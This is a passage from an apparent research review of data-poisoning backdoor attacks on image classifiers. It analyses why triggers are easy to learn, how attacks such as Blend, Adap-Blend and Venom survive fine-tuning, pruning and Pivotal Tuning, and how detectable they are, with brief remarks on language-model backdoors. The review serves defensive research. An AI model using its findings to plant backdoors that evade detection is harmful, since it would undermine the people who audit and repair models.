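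A data-only attacker also doesn't know the architecture or the random seed. Two networks trained on the same images from different random weights will not give the same neuron the same role, so this attacker cannot target particular neurons. Venom's attacker picks neurons from a clean model and trains the backdoored model from an early checkpoint of the same run, which probably helps those neurons keep their roles.

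Not knowing the architecture matters much less if the attacker only wants the network to learn the trigger. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, before any defence, BadNets had an ASR of 95.1% on one network and 94.8% on the other. Blend reached 99.7% and 99.9%, and SSBA 95.6% and 97.5%. Lukas and Kerschbaum point to earlier findings that architecture can strongly affect an attack's robustness, so a trigger that works on an unknown network may still not survive repair.

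Poisoners also get no feedback. When Zhao and colleagues tried the label-consistent attack (LC) on German traffic signs, it failed to plant a backdoor because the target class had only 210 images, so they switched to another class. On CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 images, LC reached an ASR of only 17% before any defence. A real poisoner would not discover such a failure until they tried the trigger on the deployed system, when it would be too late to change the data.

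Ordinary training tends to give the trigger its own feature. Zhao and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classification, on models with ordinary BadNets and Input-aware backdoors, and it highlighted the trigger in both. They also compared how the neurons most important to the target class respond to clean images in a clean model and to triggered images in the BadNets model. The responses were not very similar. With Venom, they became very similar, and the highlighted region moved from the trigger to the object in the picture.

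A poisoner might be able to change this last tendency with a better trigger, since the trigger is one of the few things they choose. Whether this would work depends on why networks learn triggers so easily.

### Why triggers are easy to learn

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyse an attacker who can only corrupt data. The attacker adds a fixed trigger $\eta$ to a share $\rho$ of the inputs and gives them all the target label. The attack succeeds if, as the dataset grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs shrink at least as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs. When the trigger is large enough relative to the gap between the classes, the error on triggered inputs satisfies

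$$r^{\text{bd}} \le \frac{r^{\text{poi}}}{\rho} + \frac{C}{\rho^{a}}\Big[\max_i h_i\big(\|\eta\|_2/4\big)\Big]^{a}.$$

Here $r^{\text{poi}}$ is the model's ordinary error on data drawn from the poisoned distribution, and $C$ and $a$ are constants that depend on the loss. The function $h_i(s)$ is the probability that a clean input of class $i$ lies at least $s$ from the class average in the trigger's direction. More training data usually reduces the first term but not the second. The second term is small only if the trigger shifts an image farther than clean images normally vary in that direction.

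Suppose an attacker has added a trigger to 10% of the birds and relabelled them as aeroplanes. If the trigger changes nothing, the network cannot distinguish triggered birds from the others, and its best guess is always "bird" because 90% of the birds have that label. If the trigger instead shifts one feature that follows a bell curve among birds, a classifier that makes as few errors as possible would classify 4% of triggered birds as aeroplanes when the shift is one standard deviation, 46% when it is two, and 93% when it is four.

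The shift therefore has to be large compared with the natural variation, but it can be small in pixels. Wang and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, the best direction for a trigger of a given length is the one in which clean data vary least. The trigger's length must grow roughly as $\sqrt{\ln n}$ with the number of samples $n$. If clean data do not vary in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds, however small. Wang and colleagues suggest that image data often come close to this condition, which would explain why triggers too faint to see can work. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, WaNet and Adap-Blend made relatively larger changes in low-variance directions than BadNets did. Raising the pixel value of an ordinary patch from 15 to 30 (out of 255) still increased the share of triggered images classified as the target class from 87% to 99%.

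A trigger can therefore be easy to learn even when the altered image looks almost the same as the original. But the network must still distinguish a triggered bird from a clean one to give them different labels. For a backdoor to match benign activations, as Zhao and colleagues propose, the triggered bird's activations would instead have to resemble those of a real aeroplane. Wang and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because their lower bound on the error depends on how many clean inputs from the non-target class lie near the triggered ones. Overlap with the target class does not hurt the attack, because those inputs already have the label the attacker wants.

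Some triggers themselves make a bird resemble an aeroplane. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) show that a strong enough trigger of this kind fools even a model trained on clean data, and they don't count this as a backdoor. With any other trigger, the network has to create the resemblance by detecting the trigger in its early layers and then representing the bird as an aeroplane in later ones. The early layers must therefore retain some difference between triggered and clean birds, even if the later layers treat triggered birds and real aeroplanes alike.

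### A one-neuron model of the trigger detector

To show how poison creates a detector for the trigger, Seddik and Seddik reduce the network to one neuron:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

The linear part, $w^\top x + c$, separates two classes of Gaussian data. The squared part responds to inputs that lie far out in the direction $u$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of one class by a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger direction and relabels it. On clean data, training gives $\beta = 0$. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes and $u$ has adapted to it, a small amount of poison gives

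$$\beta \approx -\pi\,\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,(\alpha T)^2.$$

$S$ is the distance from each class average to the midpoint between the classes, and $T$ is the size of a trigger of length 1, both measured relative to the natural variation in the data. The poison has switched on a unit that the clean model did not use, and this unit pushes triggered inputs towards the target class.

The neuron that learns a feature also makes the attack easier. Its effect on a triggered input grows as $\pi\alpha^4$, compared with $\pi\alpha^2$ for a linear classifier. To get the same effect with a hundredth of the poison, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the neuron. With class statistics taken from handwritten digits and a 1% poison fraction, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.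 Clean accuracy hardly changed in either case.

By this formula, $T$ is largest in the directions where the data vary least, so triggers in those directions take the least effort, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. Seddik and Seddik claim the reverse in their own commentary, apparently by mistake.

They do not analyse repair, but their formulas suggest that this backdoor would be easy to remove. The clean task does not use the squared term. If little of the data is poisoned, a defender could set $\beta$ to zero, lose almost no accuracy and bring ASR back close to the clean model's error rate. For the same reason, the defender could prune neuron B in the four-neuron example. Retraining on plenty of clean data would also work, because with $u$ fixed the loss has a single minimum, where $\beta = 0$.

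Liu and colleagues warned that fine-tuning a deep network may end at nearby weights that still contain the backdoor. An attacker who controls training can choose the weights from which fine-tuning starts, but one who only poisons the data has to accept whatever weights the victim's training produces.

The one-neuron model probably exaggerates how separate a backdoor is from the clean task. The clean task in that model needs no squared feature, so the backdoor has no useful feature in common with it. Min and colleagues found that in real networks, triggered images can share features with the target class at low poisoning rates, so ordinary training does not always learn separate features, though it tends to.

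### How ordinary attacks survive

Zhao and colleagues' results for the original attacks, without Venom, do not show that attacks requiring control of training survive repair better than attacks that need only data. We would expect that difference if control of training protected a backdoor by itself. The table gives their figures for a VGG19-BN network on CIFAR-10, where a clean model is 92.2% accurate.

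| Attack | What the attacker controls | Accuracy before defence | ASR before defence | Mean ASR after eight defences | Lowest ASR after any defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | Data | 92.0% | 99.7% | 71.6% | 6.2% |
| SSBA | Data | 91.5% | 95.6% | 59.1% | 3.6% |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 92.1% | 71.9% | 49.1% | 20.8% |
| LC | Data | 83.5% | 99.5% | 43.2% | 0.01% |
| TrojanNN | Data, with a trained network to compute the trigger | 91.4% | 100% | 35.5% | 6.3% |
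| Input-aware | Training | 89.5% | 90.3% | 27.2% | 2.2% |
| BadNets | Data | 90.8% | 95.1% | 26.5% | 0.9% |
| WaNet | Training | 85.2% | 99.1% | 22.0% | 0.4% |

Blend and SSBA, which need only data, survived much better on average than Input-aware and WaNet. But BadNets, another data-only attack, did no better than Input-aware, and the data-only attacks differ more from one another than the two groups differ on average. For every attack except Adap-Blend, at least one defence cut the ASR to below 7%.

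The poisoning rate cannot explain the gap between Blend and SSBA on one side and Input-aware and WaNet on the other, because it was 10% for all four. (Among the eight attacks, only Adap-Blend used a different rate, 0.3%.) Starting ASR explains little of the gap, which remains when each attack is measured against its original ASR. Blend kept 72% of its original ASR on average and SSBA 62%, while Input-aware kept 30% and WaNet 22%.

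The choice of defences matters more:

| Defence | Blend | SSBA | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 86.1% | 62.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| NAD | 79.8% | 58.1% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.4% | 60.6% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 99.7% | 95.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| BNP | 99.2% | 95.6% | 3.4% | 55.2% |
| CLP | 79.6% | 88.8% | 43.9% | 81.4% |
| I-BAU | 30.8% | 7.3% | 81.0% | 28.3% |
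| NPD | 6.2% | 3.6% | 50.1% | 6.1% |

Neural Cleanse left the Blend and SSBA models unchanged, which raises their averages. Without it, the four means are 67.6%, 53.8%, 30.6% and 25.0%, so the gap narrows but remains. WaNet's mean also overstates the attack's durability, because BNP and CLP lowered the model's accuracy by 18 and 14 points. Across the six defences that kept accuracy within Zhao and colleagues' 10-point limit, WaNet's average ASR was 6.5%. But Input-aware survived I-BAU and NPD far better than Blend and SSBA did, so no attack in the table is the most durable against every defence.

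Part of the gap may come from how much each attack lowers the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning changes a model little if it already classifies clean images well. The Blend, SSBA and Adap-Blend models were all within a point of a clean model's accuracy, and all kept an ASR of at least 60% after fine-tuning. The WaNet model was much less accurate, so fine-tuning had more to correct, and it removed nearly all of the backdoor. TrojanNN doesn't fit this pattern, because its model was also within a point of a clean model's accuracy but its ASR fell to 8%.

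The triggers also differ in how much they change the image, as measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio. Blend changes it far more than WaNet does, which might make Blend's backdoor harder to erase. But Input-aware changes the image nearly as much as Blend, and its backdoor survived much less often.

Control of training didn't help Input-aware and WaNet, probably because neither attack uses it to survive repair. Input-aware uses it to make a different trigger for each image, and WaNet uses it to make the network ignore every warp except the chosen one. When Zhao and colleagues used the same control to imitate benign activations, the mean ASR after repair rose from 27% to 47% for Input-aware and from 22% to 53% for WaNet. Both were still below the 72% that Blend achieved with only poisoned data and without Venom.

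## The number of poisoned samples: robustness against detectability

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that poisoning more samples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. In a 2023 study by Min and colleagues, however, fine-tuning removed backdoors planted with many poisoned images and failed to remove those planted with few. Both findings could be right, because the two groups tested different defences and mostly different amounts of poison.

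### The two games

Lukas and Kerschbaum define each property as a game. In the robustness game, the defender trains a model on $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned images, repairs it with $r$ trusted images and deploys it. The result is the deployed model's accuracy and ASR on new images. An attack is robust if the defender can't lower ASR without losing a lot of accuracy.

The detectability game involves two models, one trained on $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned images and the other on $n+m$ clean images. A coin toss decides which one the defender examines. The defender has that model's weights and the $r$ trusted images but not the training data, and must decide whether the model has a backdoor. Guessing is right half the time, and 0.5 is also the chance level for the detectability figures below.

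They count detection as a defeat for the attacker because a suspicious defender may call in human reviewers, distrust the model's output for one class, or discard the model and retrain. But retraining on the same data would plant the backdoor again, so the defender would also have to clean or replace the dataset.

### Calibrated trigger inversion

Their detector is a modified Neural Cleanse, in which the defender compares the suspect model with a copy repaired by Pivotal Tuning. For each class $c$, the defender starts from a random pattern $T$ the size of an image and adjusts it to minimise

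$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{\tilde\theta}(x \oplus T),\, c) + L(f_{\theta^*}(x \oplus T),\, y)\big].$$

Here $f_{\tilde\theta}$ is the suspect model, $f_{\theta^*}$ is the repaired copy, $y$ is the correct label, and $\oplus$ adds the pattern to the image. The first term is small when the pattern makes the suspect model classify images as class $c$. The second is small when the repaired copy still classifies the same images correctly.

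The score for each class is the difference between the pattern's success rates on the two models, and the highest score over all classes is the model's suspicion score. Suppose one pattern makes the suspect model classify 98% of images as aeroplanes but fools the repaired copy on only 3%. Its score is 0.95. A pattern shaped like an aeroplane might succeed on 98% and 90%, and would score only 0.08. (The published pseudocode subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy on the correct labels instead. That would give a planted trigger a score near zero, so it is probably a slip.)

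The search looks for one fixed pattern, but it also works to some extent on triggers that vary between images, such as warps and reflections. Lukas and Kerschbaum attribute this to the poisoned class being unusually sensitive to small changes. The recovered pattern may look little like the real trigger, and fine-tuning on it often fails to remove the backdoor.

The detector also depends on the repair removing the backdoor. If Pivotal Tuning leaves the backdoor intact, both models respond to the trigger and the score stays low. This may be another reason the parameter-controlled backdoor, which survived Pivotal Tuning, was hard to detect.

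### Detectability as the poison increases

Lukas and Kerschbaum measured the trade-off by varying the number of poisoned images in a BadNets attack. The trigger was a picture of an apple that covers less than 1% of the image. For each setting, they trained ten poisoned models on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Share of the training set | ASR | Detectability |
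|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 20 | 0.04% | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label BadNets | 750 | 1.5% | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 100 | 0.008% | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 4,000 | 0.3% | 93% | 0.96 |

Calibrated trigger inversion did better than Neural Cleanse at every setting. Still, a detectability of 0.80 means that a clean model looks more suspicious than a backdoored one a fifth of the time. A defender with a single model also has to choose a threshold.

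Detectability on CIFAR-10 hardly rose once ASR was close to 100%. In a separate test with 50 poisoned images, detectability was 0.76. If it stays at this level up to thousands of images, an attacker who adds more poison gains robustness at little extra risk from this detector. The trade-off between robustness and detectability on CIFAR-10 would then apply mainly to attackers who poison fewer than about 20 images.

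Lukas and Kerschbaum conclude that attacks of equal strength are easier to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. However, they trained the CIFAR-10 models from scratch and planted the ImageNet backdoors by fine-tuning models already trained on clean data, which may explain part of the difference.

### Repair as the poison increases

Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired the models with Pivotal Tuning, using 1% of the training set as clean data. Repair lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about 1 point when its training set contained 10 poisoned images, and by nearly 2 points when it contained 2,000. A 200-fold increase in poison therefore added about one point to the loss, which stayed within the 2-point limit. On ImageNet, BadNets attacks with up to 10,000 poisoned images also became more robust as the number rose. The defender repaired two clean-label ImageNet models but failed on the one with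 the most poison, which had 500 poisoned images, each repeated 50 times in training. They repeated the images because the clean-label attacks were otherwise too weak to study.

The defence may cause some of this accuracy loss even without poison. To measure that part separately, *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) paired each backdoored model with a counterpart trained in the same way with almost no poison, then put both through the same defence. The counterparts of the BadNets models lost 0.13 points of accuracy under fine-tuning and 5.70 under I-BAU. Fine-Pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 when the defender had all of it. The repair curves for Pivotal Tuning compare only poisoned models, so any model might lose the point that was lost at 10 poisoned images. Only the additional point lost at 2,000 images is evidence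 that more poison makes repair harder.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also compared six published attacks. Adap-Patch is a version of Adap-Blend that uses a patch, Refool uses reflections as triggers, and Adv uses an adversarial trigger computed on another model. Lukas and Kerschbaum treat the last three attacks for each dataset as clean-label.

| Dataset | Attack | Poisoned images | ASR before repair | Detectability | ASR after repair with 1% clean data | With 2.5% |
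|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 50 | 100% | 0.76 | 3% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 50 | 94% | 0.65 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 50 | 100% | 0.73 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adv | 500 | 98% | 0.68 | 1% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Refool | 500 | 38% | 0.70 | 3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 500 | 29% | 0.65 | 4% | 2% |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 4,000 | 97% | 0.97 | 20% | 4% |
| ImageNet | Adap-Blend | 4,000 | 56% | 0.95 | 44% | 5% |
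| ImageNet | Adap-Patch | 4,000 | 75% | 1.00 | 48% | 3% |
| ImageNet | Adv | 500 × 50 | 46% | 0.55 | 7% | 2% |
| ImageNet | Refool | 500 × 50 | 74% | 1.00 | 3% | 1% |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 500 × 50 | 20% | 0.63 | 2% | 1% |

On ImageNet, the three attacks that kept an ASR of 20% or more after repair with 1% clean data were easy to detect. Adv was almost undetectable but did not survive repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum's own attack, which uses several small triggers, survived repair but was also easy to detect. They conclude that no poisoning attack they tested was both robust and undetectable.

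This conclusion rests on seven attacks, one repair method and one detector. On CIFAR-10, Pivotal Tuning removed all six published backdoors, so the table shows no trade-off there. The ImageNet results fit a trade-off better, but the attacks differ in trigger and labels as well as in the number of poisoned samples.

### Why fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates

Min and colleagues (2023) planted BadNets, Blend, SSBA and LC backdoors in ResNet-18 models at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% (up to 10% for LC). They held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 2% of the total, as the defender's clean data. They compared plain fine-tuning with linear probing, which retrains only the final classifier, at three learning rates each. They looked mainly at results where accuracy stayed around 92%.

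Both methods worked at poisoning rates of 10% and above, where linear probing brought ASR below 5% for every attack and reduced accuracy by no more than 2.5 points. At 5% and below, both methods failed against BadNets, Blend and SSBA. LC could still be removed at 5% but not below. The table gives the results for the two lowest rates.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR before defence | After linear probing | After plain fine-tuning |
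|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Blend | 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% |
| Blend | 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 12.7% |
| LC | 1% | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% |
| LC | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SSBA's figures are low partly because its backdoor was weak to begin with. Min and colleagues saw the same general pattern with two larger networks and on German traffic signs.

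To explain it, Min and colleagues plotted the features of models with Blend backdoors using t-SNE, a method that places images with similar features close together on a plane. At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed a cluster away from real images of the target class. A defender can then retrain the classifier to stop assigning that cluster to the target class. At 1%, the triggered images were mixed in with the target class, which they call entanglement, and the classifier could not reject them while still accepting the real ones.

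They don't explain why fewer poisoned images lead to more entanglement. One possible reason is that triggered images then make up a smaller share of the target class. In the dirty-label CIFAR-10 example, they are half of all "aeroplane" images at a 10% rate but only one in eleven at 1%, so the network may gain less from representing them separately at the lower rate.

t-SNE plots can distort distances, and these covered only one attack at two rates. Stronger evidence comes from repair methods that force the features to move. Feature shift tuning (FST), which pushes the final classifier away from its old weights, left an average ASR of 0.5% at low poisoning rates on CIFAR-10. At rates of 10% to 30% it left at most 3.3%.

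FST also worked on attacks designed to entangle features. In Adap-Patch, some triggered images keep their correct labels. As Min and colleagues increased the number of these images from 150 to 450, the ASR before FST fell from 97% to 54%, while the ASR after FST rose from 0.3% to 5.4%. More entanglement therefore protected the backdoor slightly but made it much less reliable before the defence was applied.

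### Whether the results conflict

Lukas and Kerschbaum and Min and colleagues both trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch, but most other conditions differed:

| | Lukas and Kerschbaum | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Pivotal Tuning | Plain fine-tuning and linear probing |
| Clean images | 500 | 1,000 |
| Poisoned images | 10 to 2,000 | About 250 to 10,000 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.02% to 4% | 0.5% to 20% |
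| Limit on accuracy | Loss of at most 2 points | Accuracy of about 92%, a loss of 2 to 3 points |

Min and colleagues saw the change between poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, above the highest rate in Lukas and Kerschbaum's CIFAR-10 curves. Where the ranges overlap, Pivotal Tuning rearranges the features and plain fine-tuning mostly leaves them in place, a difference that Min and colleagues consider decisive. More poison could make a backdoor slightly harder to remove with Pivotal Tuning, and much more poison could make it easy to remove with fine-tuning.

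Their fine-tuning results are harder to reconcile. Both papers' BadNets backdoors had an ASR of 100% before fine-tuning. Lukas and Kerschbaum used 50 poisoned images, and fine-tuning with weight decay lowered the ASR to between 8% and 13%, depending on the amount of clean data. Min and colleagues used about 250, and plain fine-tuning left the ASR at 99%. The weight decay or a better choice of settings may explain the gap. Alternatively, robustness to fine-tuning may rise as the number of poisoned images goes from tens to hundreds, then fall again in the thousands. The results for NAD and Fine-Pruning do fit Min and colleagues' finding, since the backdoor with 50 images kept an ASR of at least 95% after NAD and at least 60% after Fine-Pruning.

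The effect of the poisoning rate also changed direction within Min and colleagues' experiments. This table gives the remaining ASR for BadNets. Swin is a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which they then fine-tuned on poisoned data.

| Network and dataset | Defence | 5% rate | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | FT-SAM (simplified) | 3.0% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | I-BAU | 1.8% | 2.9% | 10.0% |
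| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning from a random classifier | 20.0% | 16.7% | 79.3% |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | FT-SAM (simplified) | 99.4% | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | I-BAU | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92.8% |
| Swin, Tiny ImageNet | FT-SAM (simplified) | 81.9% | 98.4% | 60.5% |
| Swin, Tiny ImageNet | I-BAU | 80.5% | 95.5% | 84.2% |
| Swin, Tiny ImageNet | Fine-tuning from a random classifier | 15.2% | 1.2% | 0.03% |

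In ResNet-18, the backdoor survived best at the lowest poisoning rate, but in Swin it usually survived better at a higher one. Lukas and Kerschbaum's ImageNet models, which like Swin were first trained on clean data, also retained the backdoor better at a higher rate. A backdoor added to a trained network may behave differently from one the network learns from the start. The effect of the poisoning rate also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of Blend after I-BAU was 43.5% at a 5% rate but only 15.7% at 0.5%.

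### The experiment that would decide it

To test this directly, researchers could train the same network with the same trigger at poisoning rates from 0.01% to 20%, several times each. They would then repair every model with plain fine-tuning, FST and Pivotal Tuning, using the same clean images and the same limit on accuracy loss, and run the detector on the same models. Repairing matching models trained without poison would show how much each method reduces accuracy when there is no backdoor. Researchers could also create a second set of poisoned models by fine-tuning clean ones, to test whether the starting point matters.

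The clean images need to be the same because their source can change the result. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, a 2025 comparison of repair methods, found that the methods worked much worse when the defender's images came from a different source than the training data.

Research from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of this experiment. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced BadNets' ASR to 5% or less in all 11 models in BackdoorBench's set-up, which had a 10% poisoning rate. In their own set-up, which had a 5% rate, fine-tuning did so in only one of eight models and left an average ASR of 37%. This matches the change that Min and colleagues saw between 5% and 10% poisoning. However, the two set-ups also used different networks and training, and Xu and colleagues advise against comparing the two sets of figures.

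Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, report an attack that challenges the idea that too little poison makes a backdoor fragile. With a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or five CIFAR-10 images, it kept an ASR above 85% after FT-SAM and NAD. The trigger is optimised on another model, and if it also fools networks trained without the poison, a defender would have little to remove. The comparison with other attacks is hard to interpret, because Feng and colleagues state that BadNets needs a 7% rate to exceed an ASR of 90%, but Lukas and Kerschbaum reached 99% with a rate of 0.04%. The detectors in Feng and colleagues' main tests examine inputs rather than the finished model, so the results don't show how the attack would perform in the detectability game.

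Results for other defences and models are also mixed. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) describes low poisoning rates as a long-standing difficulty for defences, although its own method remained effective at low rates on CIFAR-10. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) diverts the backdoor into a separate branch of the network during training, and it worked faster at higher poisoning rates. But in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the ASR remaining after the older defences were applied generally rose as the poisoning rate increased from 10% to 50%. ASR without any defence also rose, so the backdoors may simply have been stronger.

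None of these comparisons separates the number of poisoned samples from their share of the data. Lukas and Kerschbaum acknowledge that they varied only the number of poisoned samples, and cite earlier work in which changing the amount of clean data had mixed effects. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) kept the poisoned examples the same and added clean ones. Models fine-tuned on a small poisoned set sometimes failed to learn the backdoor, but learned it reliably when the same examples were mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. The researchers attribute this to the clean examples showing the model which feature goes with the bad behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) also reports that the number of poisoned examples, not their share, determined whether a language model learned its backdoor.

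These two results concern how a model learns a backdoor, and repair may depend on other factors. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of poisoned images at 500 and varying the number of clean ones. If entanglement defeats fine-tuning, survival should depend on the poisoned share of the target class, and lowering that share by adding clean images to the class should make the backdoor harder to remove.

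## Poisoned samples that share features with benign ones

In Min and colleagues' experiments, backdoors survived plain fine-tuning when the features of triggered images overlapped with those of the target class. The overlap came from a low poisoning rate, but an attacker can also try to produce it deliberately through the choice of images, triggers and labels. Most published attacks of this kind are designed to evade defences that search the training data or look for the trigger. Much of the evidence on whether they survive model repair therefore comes from other researchers.

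### Mixed features and shared neurons

Zhao and colleagues propose that poisoned samples should activate the network the way benign ones do. This combines two properties that can occur separately. Triggered images can mix with the target class in latent space, and researchers usually measure this mixing near the end of the network. The backdoor can also share neurons with the clean task, so a defender can't remove it without losing accuracy.

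Adding an earlier neuron, T, to the four-neuron example shows the difference. T outputs 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. When active, it raises C by 2.0 and lowers D by 2.8. A triggered bird then has the same last-layer activations as a clean aeroplane (0.1 for B, 2.0 for C and 0.2 for D), so those activations can't distinguish the two. But T does nothing on clean images, so a defender who prunes it removes the backdoor without reducing accuracy. When the backdoor instead shared neuron C at an activation of 5.0, triggered birds were easy to distinguish from aeroplanes, but pruning C ruined the aeroplane class.

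An attack that evades a search for clusters in latent space may still depend on a few neurons that a defender can remove. Xu and colleagues found such neurons even in attacks designed to hide differences in features between poisoned and benign samples.

### Triggered images with their true labels

Qi and colleagues designed Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch to defeat filters that look for two clusters among the training images of one class. They suggest two reasons why poisoned and clean images form separate clusters. The network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it overwhelms everything else in the image. It may also learn the backdoor as a separate task, largely unrelated to recognising objects, so training does not push it to represent poisoned and clean images alike.

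Their remedy is to put the trigger on images from all classes but relabel only some of them. With target class $t$, the label rule is

$$F(x, y) = \begin{cases} t & \text{with probability } 1-\eta \\ y & \text{with probability } \eta. \end{cases}$$

The images that keep their true label $y$ limit how strongly the network can respond to the trigger. Suppose the network knows only that an image shows a bird with the trigger. It minimises cross-entropy by predicting "aeroplane" with probability $1-\eta$, so the best gap between the aeroplane and bird logits is

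$$z_{\text{aeroplane}} - z_{\text{bird}} = \ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

In an ordinary dirty-label attack $\eta$ is 0, the gap has no upper limit, and training keeps widening it. The best gap is 2.2 if a tenth of the triggered images keep their labels, and 0 if half do. A large network can do better by learning each triggered image's label, but to do this it has to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger. Qi and colleagues expect this to blend the trigger's features with those of the object.

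Keeping the correct labels on some triggered images also weakens the attack, so the attacker puts only weakened triggers in the training images and uses the full trigger at test time. Suppose a clean bird scores 4 points higher for bird than for aeroplane, and half the triggered images keep their labels. The network then learns to add 4 points to the aeroplane score when the weak trigger is present, which makes the two scores equal. If a trigger twice as strong adds 8 points, aeroplane leads by 4, and the network assigns it a probability of 98%. The weakened triggers also differ from one image to the next, which makes the poisoned samples less likely to form a cluster.

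TaCT, an earlier data-only attack, relabels images with the trigger as the target class only if they come from one chosen class, and keeps the correct labels on images with the trigger from other classes. Qi and colleagues found that this reduced the separation between poisoned and benign samples, but a clear gap remained when the victim trained with standard data augmentation.

None of this explicitly protects the neurons involved. The correctly labelled images discourage a strong trigger signal, but the network can still detect the trigger with dedicated neurons as long as their effect is moderate.

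### Adversarial clean-label samples

A clean-label attacker can't use a wrong label to teach the model the trigger. The label-consistent attack (LC) instead makes the images hard to recognise with an adversarial perturbation, a change computed to mislead a model.

Lukas and Kerschbaum tested a version called Adv, in which the adversarial perturbation is itself the trigger. Unlike a patch of random pixels, an adversarial perturbation imitates features that networks use to recognise objects, which challenges the assumption that triggers are unrelated to useful features. If the clean task needs those features, a repair can't simply remove them from the model.

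Their implementation tests only part of this idea. They computed the disturbance on a model trained on ImageNet and always aimed it at that dataset's "banister" class. CIFAR-10 has no such class, so its poisoned images contained natural features, but not those of the target class. Grond's trigger comes closer to the idea because it imitates the target class.

### Results after repair

Lukas and Kerschbaum tested Adv, along with Qi and colleagues' attacks, against five repair methods. The table gives the percentage ASR left on CIFAR-10 after repair, first with 1% of the training set as clean data and then with 5%. Repair was allowed to lower accuracy by at most 2 points. Every figure comes from a single run, and Lukas and Kerschbaum reimplemented all the attacks.

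| Attack | Pivotal Tuning | Fine-tuning with weight decay | Fine-Pruning | NAD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3 → 3 | 13 → 9 | 69 → 60 | 98 → 98 | 13 → 10 |
| Adap-Blend | 0 → 1 | 45 → 9 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 12 | 72 → 79 |
| Adap-Patch | 0 → 0 | 12 → 8 | 100 → 100 | 76 → 54 | 53 → 11 |
| Adv | 1 → 1 | 64 → 13 | 95 → 95 | 95 → 95 | 95 → 95 |
| Refool | 3 → 2 | 6 → 6 | 29 → 38 | 26 → 18 | 26 → 33 |
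| WaNet | 4 → 3 | 14 → 8 | 14 → 16 | 28 → 25 | 28 → 28 |

Refool and WaNet started at only 38% and 29%, so their low figures partly reflect weak backdoors. The other four started at 94% or more.

Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and Adv all survived Fine-Pruning better than BadNets did. For CIFAR-10, Lukas and Kerschbaum searched for the best settings and chose to prune 96% of the channels, starting with those least active on clean images. A backdoor that still works at full strength after this probably shares some of the channels that clean images activate most, unless fine-tuning rebuilt it. But Pivotal Tuning, which rearranges the latent space, lowered the ASR of all three attacks to 1% or less with 500 clean images, so any such sharing did not protect them against it.

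The result also casts doubt on how thoroughly Adap-Blend mixes triggered images with the target class. Pivotal Tuning moves the target class's clean images to new positions, and if triggered images were indistinguishable from these, they would have moved too. ASR fell to zero, so the triggered images evidently did not move with the clean ones.

The advantage over BadNets also depends on the defence. With 5% clean data, fine-tuning with weight decay left all three dirty-label attacks at 8% or 9%. NAD reduced Adap-Blend to 12% but left BadNets at 98%. Adv was at 95% in nine tests (three defences, each with three amounts of clean data), probably because those defences hardly changed the model before they finished or reached the limit on accuracy loss.

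The ImageNet results, in the same format, are less favourable to the defender when clean data is scarce.

| Attack | ASR before repair | Pivotal Tuning | Fine-tuning with weight decay | Fine-Pruning | NAD | Neural Cleanse |
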